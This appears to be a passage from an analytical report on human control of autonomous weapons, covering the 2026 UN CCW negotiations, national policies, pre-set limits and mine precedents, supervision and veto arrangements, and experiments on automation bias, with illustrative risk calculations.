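States also disagreed about how binding the list of measures should be, even within a non-binding document. The ICRC regarded all of them as necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary from case to case. It noted that the list already left commanders considerable freedom because it set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted them introduced with the words "where appropriate". Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options.

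The Chair's solution was an introductory line that Norway approvingly described as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This helped delegations reach agreement, but it is of little use to a staff officer deciding whether an order may omit a time limit. The safer course is to require a justification under IHL for each omission. The ICRC's legal argument supports this, and the UN text does not forbid states from being stricter.

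### Readings placed on record

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read each "must" as binding a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Commanders in a multinational force could therefore have different treaty duties even when the same UN text applies to all of them.

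Norway, Pakistan, Denmark and China all accepted that the law does not always require constant human control. They disagreed about whether people must be able to step back in when the situation changes, and Türkiye's statement does not settle that question.

Türkiye also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters a human had authorised beforehand. France later listed limits on a weapon's changes to its own parameters among the unresolved matters. Either the group cut the provision on such changes in its last hours, or France found what remained too weak. The difference matters to anyone relying on pre-set limits, because those limits provide little control if the weapon can change them.

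Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), but said states should decide its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to have advantages from the standpoint of IHL. On this view, the UN text gives a commander no reason to prefer limits set in advance, constant supervision or the ability to take back control, and the commander follows national orders.

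Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and called the outcome "quite below our expectations". Like Brazil and Mexico, it still wanted to negotiate a treaty based on the agreed elements. Switzerland had called the 3 September draft a minimum basis and warned against weakening it further.

In August, before the final changes, the ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations but identified two major gaps: it did not restrict targets to military objectives by nature, and it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC also named provisions that states had to retain, including the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, and the requirements of predictability and reliability. According to Brazil, the group then dropped both the prohibition and the requirements, so the ICRC's praise for the July draft does not apply to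 the adopted report.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. Several states had argued beforehand that more discussion without a goal would be pointless. Austria said another mandate for discussion would not resolve the open issues, and Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days a year if the group continued as before. Singapore answered that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed outside it. The United States wanted more time, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law in practice.

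The group received a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing IHL already governs the technology. Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. Because the CCW works by consensus, a single state can block a treaty.

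Many states do want a binding protocol, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for one. JURIST cites a count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The count comes from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, omits that some of these states are only open to negotiating. The count is good evidence of broad willingness to negotiate, but it doesn't show that 98 governments agree on what a treaty should require. Even supporters of a treaty disagreed in September about whether control must include a capacity to intervene.

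Swiss Ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the mandate as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Either way, new international rules on these weapons are unlikely until at least the end of 2028 unless states act outside the CCW, and the choice of control arrangement will depend mainly on existing IHL and national policy.

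### Supervision, recall or neither

The four national positions below combine domestic policy with what governments have told the GGE. Statements to the GGE indicate which arrangements a government wants to keep available, but they are not orders to its troops.

The main American policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its January 2023 version required designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Weapons had to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. The directive did not specify which levels of judgment were appropriate, and it did not require supervision or recall for every weapon.

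The directive also created an administrative incentive for supervision. Senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the 2023 version exempted some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A system counted as supervised if an operator could intervene and stop an engagement before the damage became unacceptable. According to Pakistan, the United States proposed during the September talks that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Both the directive and this proposal allow human control to come mostly from limits set in advance.

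British policy allows more than one form of human control. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, required context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, either through real-time supervision or by setting the weapon's operational parameters. The British delegation took a similar position in September, when it warned against focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life. It said that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and military advantage, and that armed forces put those judgements into practice through controls on the weapon and on how and where they use it. This approach does not make supervision or the ability to take back control compulsory, although a particular mission may need one of them.

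France comes closer to requiring recall. Its position in the 2025 consultation included monitoring by an operator and, in some situations, deactivation where feasible. In 2021, its defence ethics committee had distinguished fully autonomous weapons, which can change their own operating rules without human supervision, from partially autonomous ones that France could accept under conditions. That distinction helps explain why the French delegation regretted that the question of mission parameters was left unresolved. But because France included deactivation only where feasible, its position leaves a gap for weapons that operate underwater or under jamming, where recall may be impossible.

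In September, China used some of the strongest language about human control but asked for some of the loosest measures. It wanted the paragraph to centre on control, which it said already includes judgement, but also wanted to keep the statement that control need not be constant. It proposed removing scale, duration and geographical scope from the list of limits, leaving only the types of targets. China argued that armed forces can meet the requirements of IHL in different ways on different battlefields. But if a weapon has a target profile for tanks and no limit on time or area, it is hard to predict who will be near a tank when the weapon finds it.

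China also feared that a rule against changing parameters after activation could amount to constant human control of the whole process. It proposed that developers incorporate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", which would not oblige a state to make every weapon recallable. However, China's separate criteria for unacceptable weapons include the impossibility of terminating them. The Chinese delegate gave the example of small weapons that deactivate automatically after disconnection, when no human can influence them any longer. An enemy could end such a weapon's mission by jamming its link, but the weapon would not keep searching for targets after its operators had lost the ability to call it off.

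## Setting limits before release

A weapon that shuts down when its communications link fails does so because somebody programmed it to before launch. If nobody will watch a weapon after launch, people can restrict it only through instructions like this one or through their choice of where to use it. An officer who launches such a weapon cannot respond if a truck drives into the search area, but can choose a valley without a road, limit the search to twenty minutes and set a target profile that trucks don't match.

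### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms and conflict, worked with the ICRC to sort the measures available. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe three types of control:

- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, its area, its active time and its effects, and include fail-safe mechanisms.
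- Controls on its surroundings keep civilians and civilian objects out of its reach. Armed forces can use the weapon only where there are none, or close an area with barriers and warnings.
- Controls through human involvement, which they call human–machine interaction, let trained users supervise the weapon, step in and deactivate it.

Pre-set limits are controls on the weapon and its surroundings, while constant supervision and the ability to take back control are both forms of human involvement. This division is imperfect because keeping civilians away may take work after release. For example, a navy that closes a stretch of sea needs ships or aircraft to turn traffic back for as long as the weapon is active, even if nobody is supervising the weapon itself. If a fishing boat gets through and the weapon has no communications link, the patrol can still try to move the boat.

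In June 2019 SIPRI and the ICRC brought experts to Stockholm to apply these ideas to fictional missions on land, at sea, under water and in the air. The exercise varied the target profile, the sensors, the communication links and the presence of civilians. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that no single combination of measures is likely to suit every mission.

They also state that every foreseeable mission needs all three types of control. Yet they accept that supervision might be unnecessary in "some narrow circumstances", when a weapon targets only objects and the other controls make the user sufficiently certain that it will not endanger anyone or anything the law protects. These statements are consistent only if training, which they count as human involvement, can serve as the human control in such a mission. They expect these missions to be rare because supervision seems necessary to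 them in "all but the most static and predictable" settings. They doubt that controls on a weapon and its surroundings would ever be enough if the weapon targets people.

### What each limit does

A limit on targets depends on both the category of target and how precisely the weapon's target profile represents it. A profile for armoured vehicles might require a certain heat pattern, weight, speed and electromagnetic signature all at once. Each added feature rules out some civilian objects, but also some real targets, such as a tank with a cold engine. Planners can add a no-strike list that marks schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be. A list based on a map can protect a hospital but not an ambulance, because ambulances move.

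People can limit the area a weapon covers by fixing it in place, programming a boundary or steering the vehicle that carries it. A smaller area contains fewer objects that could trigger a strike by mistake, and scouts can examine it more thoroughly beforehand. The boundary has to allow for the weapon's effects, because a munition that hits a target just inside the line can still kill people outside it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect the user to know the number and type of munitions the weapon can deliver.

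A time limit restricts how long the officer's information has to stay true. The user can program the limit into the weapon or deactivate the weapon remotely when the time is up. Remote deactivation needs a working link, so only a programmed limit works on a weapon without one.

Limiting the number of strikes caps the harm that one mistaken activation can do, though it does not make the weapon more accurate. The ICRC points to a precedent in the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), which bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets. The ban does not cover munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features, which are meant to keep it from remaining dangerous.

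Designers must also decide what the weapon does when it reaches one of its limits or malfunctions. It can stop, return to a set place or destroy itself. Each option can cause harm in some places. A weapon that explodes in the air may injure people below, while one that only switches off leaves explosives on the ground where someone could find them.

### Why warships suit pre-set limits better than trucks

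All these limits work better against some targets than others because of how the law defines a military objective. An object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hill can qualify by its location, a hotel by its use as troop quarters, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. Like the bus that carries soldiers for a while, any of these can stop qualifying once the troops have moved on. For the bridge, somebody also has to judge what the enemy intends.

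Tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets, warships, military radars and missiles are military objectives by nature, so an officer can classify them before release and expect the classification to last. They also tend to be easier to tell apart from civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. A weapon that targets utility trucks used by soldiers may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The UN text no longer includes the restriction to military objects, but a commander can still adopt the stricter limit of attacking only military objectives by nature.

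This limit doesn't protect people near the target, since a tank next to a clinic still matches the target profile. It also doesn't guarantee that a strike will bring any military advantage, because a tank that its crew has wrecked and abandoned may match the profile too. The ICRC claims only that the military contribution of such objects varies less and depends less on context.

Incoming missiles are the easiest case because they have no civilian use and carry no crew. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that there might be an exception for uninhabited military targets, such as missiles, rockets and drones, even under a strict ethical view that requires a human to reason about every use of force.

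### An illustrative example: ten trucks in the valley

Even a good target profile sometimes matches the wrong object, and the expected number of wrong matches depends as much on how many objects the weapon checks as on its error rate. The figures in this example do not describe a real weapon.

Suppose that ten civilian trucks in the search area resemble the target, and that the weapon has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for the target during the search. If the errors are independent, the chance that it identifies all ten correctly is 0.995 to the tenth power, or 95.1%. The weapon will therefore strike a civilian truck on 4.9% of such missions, or about one in twenty.

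With *n* look-alikes and an error probability *p* for each, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Protected look-alikes in the area | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 15, after a longer search | 7.2% |

Shrinking the search area until it holds five trucks instead of ten reduces the risk as much as halving the error rate, and an officer can do it on the day, without new software. Searching for longer raises the risk if more trucks pass through. The risk also builds up over a campaign. Across twenty missions with ten look-alikes each, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 63%.

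The calculation treats errors as independent, but software errors often have a common cause. If a canvas cover in the afternoon sun makes one truck look like a troop carrier, the weapon will probably make the same mistake about every truck with that cover. In the extreme case, the weapon misjudges either all ten trucks or none, with a 0.5% chance of misjudging all ten. The chance of at least one wrong strike is then only 0.5%, but a mission that goes wrong may hit all ten trucks. If the weapon has enough munitions to do that, the average is still one wrong strike per twenty missions.

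Shared flaws change which limits are most useful. Having five trucks instead of ten halves the damage a flaw can do, but the flaw is just as likely to appear. A cap of one strike would spare nine of the ten trucks. But the cap applies to each weapon separately, so twenty weapons with the same software could each make one strike because of the same flaw.

The error rate may also be wrong. The ICRC warns that time of day, weather and enemy countermeasures can affect how sensors perform. A rate of 0.5% measured in trials in clear winter air may be much too low for a dusty summer afternoon, and the higher rate would then apply to every truck in the valley.

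### How quickly information ages

The risk that civilians will enter the area also grows with time, however accurate the weapon is. Suppose scouts find the valley empty of civilians, and civilians arrive on average once every ten hours, with arrivals equally likely at any hour. The chance that some will have arrived within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), where e is about 2.718.

| Time since the scouts looked | Chance that civilians have arrived |
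|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 2 hours | 18% |
| 6 hours | 45% |
| 9 hours | 59% |

If civilians enter a valley that was empty when the officer assessed it, the weapon will be searching an occupied area. This may not lead to a wrong strike, because the civilians may stay well away from any target. But if the officer has to judge every possible strike in advance, as the ICRC maintains, the assessment must allow for such arrivals.

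The weapon's timer controls only part of the delay, because the chance of an arrival grows from the time somebody last looked at the valley. If the latest pictures are four hours old when the officer releases a weapon for two hours, the information is six hours old by the end of the search, and the chance of an arrival is 45%. Cutting the search to half an hour would reduce the chance only to 36%, while taking new pictures just before release would reduce it to 18%, even with the full two-hour search.

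In practice, people do not arrive at a steady rate. Few people may use a road at night, but a bombardment can drive a whole town onto it within an hour. Past traffic is a particularly poor guide to future traffic when the attacker's own operations cause the movement.

### Mines as the oldest precedent

States wrote limits of this kind into a treaty on sea mines and torpedoes as early as 1907. Hague Convention VIII, as published on the U.S. Department of State's website, banned laying unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes had to become harmless once they missed. A modern weapon that shuts down when it loses its link or leaves its search area is limited in much the same way.

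The Convention was weaker on anchored mines that stayed in place. The warring states promised only to do their utmost to make these mines harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching the mines, they had to notify shipping of the danger zones, but only as soon as military needs allowed. States that did not yet own suitable mines only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The Convention also applied only if every state in the war was a party to it. The law article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* points out that the Convention has never strictly applied in any war since, and that it does not cover modern influence mines, which can go off without contact. The article still concludes that the Convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

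On land, the CCW's *Amended Protocol II* (1996) requires at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

The backup is self-deactivation, in which a component the mine needs, such as its battery, runs out for good. If the self-destruction mechanism only just meets its standard, the backup has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that the mechanism fails to destroy. A dead battery disables the mine even if the mechanism has failed, so a single fault is less likely to make both fail. Two copies of the same shutdown software would offer much less protection, because one flaw could make both fail.

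*Amended Protocol II* allows soldiers to lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if the mines are inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. Controls on the surroundings then replace a control on the weapon. But the army no longer has to maintain the fence and the guard if enemy action forces it out of the area and makes compliance impossible, whereas a timer inside the mine would keep running after the army left.

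The standard for scattered anti-vehicle mines is looser. They need a mechanism that destroys the mine (self-destruction) or makes it inoperable (self-neutralisation), and a backup that disables it once it no longer serves its military purpose, but both are required only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC has adopted nearly the same wording for autonomous weapons that users cannot deactivate, without the feasibility exception.

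In 1997, a year after the amended protocol, most states decided that the rules for anti-personnel mines did not go far enough and agreed to ban these mines altogether. Boulanin and colleagues report that fences, signs and no-go zones had proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. A timer would have shortened the danger but not solved the problem, because the mine's target profile, a footstep, fits a farmer as well as a soldier.

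### Harpy and its successor

Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar emissions, has a much better profile, because military radars are military objectives by nature. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it as fully autonomous and advertises that armed forces can launch it from land or ships without knowing where the target is. Saxon (2016) concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that the last human decision is to launch Harpy, not to strike a particular radar.

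IAI has not always described its weapons this way. In 2015 a company representative told Saxon that a human is always in the loop when IAI's systems acquire targets, and that its systems at the time had no loitering mode. Saxon contrasts this with IAI's promotional material, in which several Harpies loiter "for many hours" and attack radars across a wide area without human help. The first claim could be true if launching the weapon counts as being in the loop. The second is harder to reconcile with IAI's product page, where the company calls Harpy a loitering munition.

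Harpy identifies targets by their radar signals, and an abandoned radar normally stops transmitting. A military radar that triggers a Harpy is therefore probably in use, which makes it more likely that destroying it will bring a military advantage. A profile based on shape would also match an abandoned tank. Civilian airports and merchant ships use radar too, so Harpy's profile has to exclude their signals. Palladyne AI, which also markets Harpy, says the seeker can identify frequencies, which should help.

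Each Harpy can strike only once, because it destroys itself on the target, though an attacker can launch many. Palladyne AI gives a mission time of up to nine hours. At the arrival rate in the example above, there is a 59% chance that civilians will have arrived by then, and the seeker would not detect them. This may not matter much if the radar stands on an isolated headland, but if it is beside a road or a block of flats, the officer can be right about the target and still wrong about who will die. Boulanin and colleagues want weapons that operate for long periods to have narrow target profiles, tight limits on area, fail-safe mechanisms and controls on the surroundings. Harpy's seeker provides the narrow target profile, and its users have to ensure the rest on each mission.

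A newer, related weapon also relaxes the limit on targets. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises a munition that combines the radar seeker with a daylight and infrared camera and can automatically search for and engage stationary and moving "targets of all types". It can attack objects that emit no signal, which brings back the problem of trucks that look like troop carriers. IAI offers the weapon both with full autonomy and with a human in the loop. A buyer who uses it unsupervised has to restrict its targets in software, because the seeker no longer limits it to radars.

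## Constant supervision: what a watching operator can catch

Constant supervision lets a person judge as late as possible, when there is a specific target to look at. An operator watching through the Mini HARPY's camera may notice that what the weapon has identified as a troop carrier is a truck full of families, which no time limit or boundary could reveal. How many mistakes this catches depends on what the weapon does if the operator doesn't respond, how many seconds the operator has, and how readily they trust the weapon's identification.

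### Approving a strike and vetoing one

An operator who approves strikes must act before the weapon can fire, while an operator with a veto must act to stop it. The difference hardly matters when the operator is alert and has time, because they would reach the same judgement either way. But if the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while one subject only to a veto fires. The difference also matters when the operator is unsure. An operator who can't tell whether a radar contact is an airliner can withhold approval and keep looking, but if they only have a veto, the weapon will fire if they look for too long.

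Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on what happens if the weapon holds fire. When a munition is searching a valley for tanks, holding fire usually means only a delay, and the tank may still be there a minute later. When a ship is under missile attack, holding fire may kill the crew, so it is easier to justify letting the ship's weapons fire unless an operator vetoes it than to justify the same arrangement for the munition.

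To protect civilians, approval must also apply to each strike. An operator who presses one button to approve every target of one type for the next ten minutes has set limits in advance, even if the procedure is called something else.

### Awareness, time and a means to intervene

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) sets three conditions for effective supervision: the operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a permanent communications link or physical controls. An operator with ten minutes to intervene still can't do so if the link is down, and won't try to if they haven't noticed the problem.

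Researchers usually divide situational awareness into three levels. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drones, describes them as perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In the valley example, the operator would have to see a truck next to the tank, realise that it carries civilians, and foresee that it will still be within range of the blast when the munition arrives. Missing any of these steps can lead to the same wrong strike.

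The operator must also know how the weapon will behave. The ICRC points out that supervisors cannot otherwise judge when to step in, and that this knowledge requires fairly predictable surroundings. A weapon in less predictable surroundings therefore needs supervision more, but its supervisor can foresee less of what it will do.

A stop order has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to respond, before the last abort point. If those steps take three seconds, an operator with a ten-second veto window has seven seconds to give the order.

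Even when all three conditions hold, the ICRC does not consider supervision a reliable safeguard. People trust machines too much, and some shift moral responsibility onto the machine, which the ICRC calls the "moral buffer". Supervised air-defence systems have also shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that they always alert the operator and leave enough time for a decision before they attack. Designers can make a munition searching for tanks circle until the operator responds, but they can't guarantee enough time with a gun defending a ship, because it must fire before the incoming missile hits.

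### An illustrative time budget

In a hypothetical example, a missile approaches a ship at 300 metres a second. The ship detects it at 20 km and has to engage it by the time it is 5 km away. The missile covers those 15 km in 50 seconds. If the system needs 10 seconds of tracking to establish what the object is and where it is heading, the operator has 40 seconds left.

| Attack | Time to cover 15 km | Left after tracking | Time per missile |
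|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 50 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Eight at once at 300 m/s | 50 s | 40 s | 5 s |
| One missile at 1,000 m/s | 15 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Eight at once at 1,000 m/s | 15 s | 5 s | 0.6 s |

In 40 seconds, an operator can compare the track with civilian flight plans and perhaps ask a colleague. In five seconds, the operator can do little more than notice the alert and react. At 0.6 seconds per missile, the crew is not judging individual targets, even if it can veto each shot.

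Dividing 40 seconds by eight is also optimistic, because it assumes the operator loses no time switching between missiles. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) treats people as able to solve only one complex problem at a time, so simultaneous problems form a queue. If each missile takes 10 seconds to check, the operator gets through four of the eight. The ship doesn't fire at the other four if it needs the operator's approval, but it fires at them unchecked if the operator only has a veto.

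Better sensors help more than faster operators. If the ship could detect the 1,000-metre-a-second missile at 30 km, the operator would have 15 seconds after tracking instead of five. Crews can also make the main decision earlier by judging whether the airspace is clear enough to switch on the automatic mode. They then rely mostly on limits set in advance, with the veto as a backup.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

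Even an operator with plenty of time may accept a wrong recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested this with 64 engineering students and a paper mock-up of a display for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Each student had to choose which missile to send to a new target, once unaided and once with symbols that ranked the candidate missiles. For half of the students the ranking was wrong, because they had intelligence that the computer's formula couldn't take into account.

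The students decided significantly faster with the ranking. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they were significantly less accurate when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Sharkey cites a very similar Tomahawk experiment to argue against software that proposes a single target. The aid here ranked several options, so this result supports his warning that ranked lists invite the same bias. The evidence is only suggestive, because the students with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to weigh, and the harder task may explain some of their errors.

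Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a harder task and a much worse adviser. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children.

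| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's physical presence did not affect how much people deferred to it, and making it talk and react like a person had only a small effect. People who felt sure of their first answer were more likely to keep it. They were also less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

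These results are alarming, but the participants had some reason to change their answers. They could not look at the symbol again to check their memory, nobody told them whether they had been right, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The experiments show how people respond when they have no independent way to check a machine and no record of its past performance. An operator whose screen shows only a symbol marked "hostile" is in much the same position.

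Knowledge of AI also affects how much people rely on it, though not linearly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

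People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But their measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the results are better evidence about reliance on AI than about errors.

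Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and this time separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier trials, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

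The cadets were much better at the task to begin with. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, close to guessing between two options. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for this. They think military education may explain the gap, but concede that they can't prove it. The three years between the surveys could also explain it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that training did not reduce excessive distrust. That figure probably overstates the distrust. The cadets' comparison covers 516 trials, almost exactly the total number of their easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer and the cadets had nothing to change.

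Together, the experiments suggest that people resist wrong advice much better when they can check it. The cadets could compare the wings with a guide and rarely gave in, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on and usually did. The tasks and the people also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that checking made the difference. But it fits the ordinary idea that a second opinion adds little without independent information.

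### What laboratory tasks cannot show

In both the robot and the aircraft experiments, the adviser was wrong about half the time. A weapon in service might be wrong once in a hundred proposals or less often, so its operator would see long runs of correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If so, the experiments may understate automation bias among operators of an accurate weapon.

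The experiments also asked participants for an answer every time, but an operator with a veto often has to notice, unprompted, that something is wrong with a strike that will otherwise go ahead. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act. No participant in these studies risked death by hesitating or had a commander who expected quick approvals. Real crews may do better because they know their equipment, or worse because they are tired and afraid.

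In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical dilemmas in military settings, military participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is weak evidence about supervising weapons, because people may not notice their own bias, and it is easier to doubt a computer's moral judgement than its reading of a blurred image.

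### One operator, several vehicles

Armed forces want one person to supervise many weapons, because a crew for each would cancel much of the saving. Engineers estimate the upper limit with a measure called fan-out. It depends on how long a vehicle can manage without attention (neglect time, *NT*) and how long the operator needs to deal with it (interaction time, *IT*):

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

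Suppose each drone can fly alone for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention. One operator can handle 300/60 + 1 = 6 drones, because the other five can fly alone while the operator attends to one.

Cummings and Mitchell objected that this assumes an operator who notices every problem at once and never has to choose between two. They added the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention (*WT*):

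fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds on average, the limit falls from six to 3.5, which in practice means three.

In an experiment measuring how long drones wait for their operator's attention, 12 people, most of them in the military or training to be officers, each supervised four simulated armed drones attacking air defences. Each participant worked with one of four levels of automation. At the highest, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, far more than queues of drones needing attention did. Counting the waiting reduced the estimated number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%. Even with the timed veto, which left operators the least to do, the estimate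 fell by 36%.

The study had only three participants at each level of automation, so the exact percentages mean little. It also measured delays rather than wrong strikes. Its main finding still matters for a veto, because an operator who hasn't noticed a problem will not object to the strike.

The formula also implies that an operator can supervise only one weapon if it may strike at any moment without warning. Nobody can safely neglect such a weapon, so *NT* is close to zero and the fan-out is one. An operator can supervise several weapons only if each one alerts them before it strikes and then waits long enough for a response. The operator then watches more for alerts than for what is happening around each weapon, and will probably miss anything the weapon fails to report.

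Alerts can still arrive too fast for an operator to handle well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If checking a proposed strike takes 10 seconds, that limit allows an operator to check about four proposals a minute in total, however many weapons they supervise.

Swarms, in which many drones coordinate among themselves, make individual weapons even harder to follow. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, but when it grew by eight or more, accuracy fell and several participants described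 feeling stressed or panicked.

The participants were online volunteers with no weapons to supervise, and a computer could easily detect a missing drone. The study therefore doesn't establish how many armed drones one person can handle, and Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one number for every task. But a commander could apply the finding about sudden increases in the number of drones. An operator coping with eight drones may not cope if a colleague's link fails and eight more appear on the screen.

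In field experiments, a swarm has also needed more than one person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team that divided the work into five roles during a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The swarm commander planned the mission but did not directly command the drones. A separate operator reported intelligence and gave tactical advice, while others looked after the drones' technical health and the work in the field. When one person is said to control a hundred drones, other people may be making this possible, and that person may or may not be able to examine a single target.

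### What a veto prevents and what it costs

Supervisors also stop strikes that should have gone ahead. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a weapon proposes 1,000 strikes, 10 of them wrong, and that a supervisor blocks 60% of the wrong strikes and 5% of the sound ones. The supervisor stops six wrong strikes and lets four go ahead, but also stops about 50 of the 990 sound ones.

The supervisor blocks about eight sound strikes for every wrong one. Over the valley, preventing six attacks on civilians is well worth this, because the weapon can usually propose the tank again. If the weapon is protecting a ship, a supervisor with the same skill can be dangerous, because each sound strike it blocks may let a missile through.

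The result also depends on how many proposals the supervisor has time to check. If the supervisor can check only half of them, a veto and an approval requirement have very different effects.

| Arrangement | Wrong strikes carried out | Sound strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 10 | 0 |
| Veto or approval, all proposals checked | 4 | 50 |
| Veto, half checked | 7 | 25 |
| Approval, half checked | 2 | 520 |

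An overloaded supervisor who can veto strikes lets most of the errors through. Requiring the supervisor to approve each strike keeps wrong strikes low but also prevents more than half of the sound ones. A commander under attack would soon be tempted to switch to a veto or to tell the operator to approve faster.

Supervision looks less worthwhile when weapons make fewer wrong strikes. If only one strike in 1,000 were wrong, the same supervisor would prevent an average of 0.6 wrong strikes in every 1,000 and still block 50 sound ones, or 83 for every wrong strike prevented. Operators who learn that almost all their vetoes were mistaken will probably veto less often and so catch fewer of the rare errors. Whether supervision is still justified then depends on how much worse a wrong strike is than a blocked sound one.

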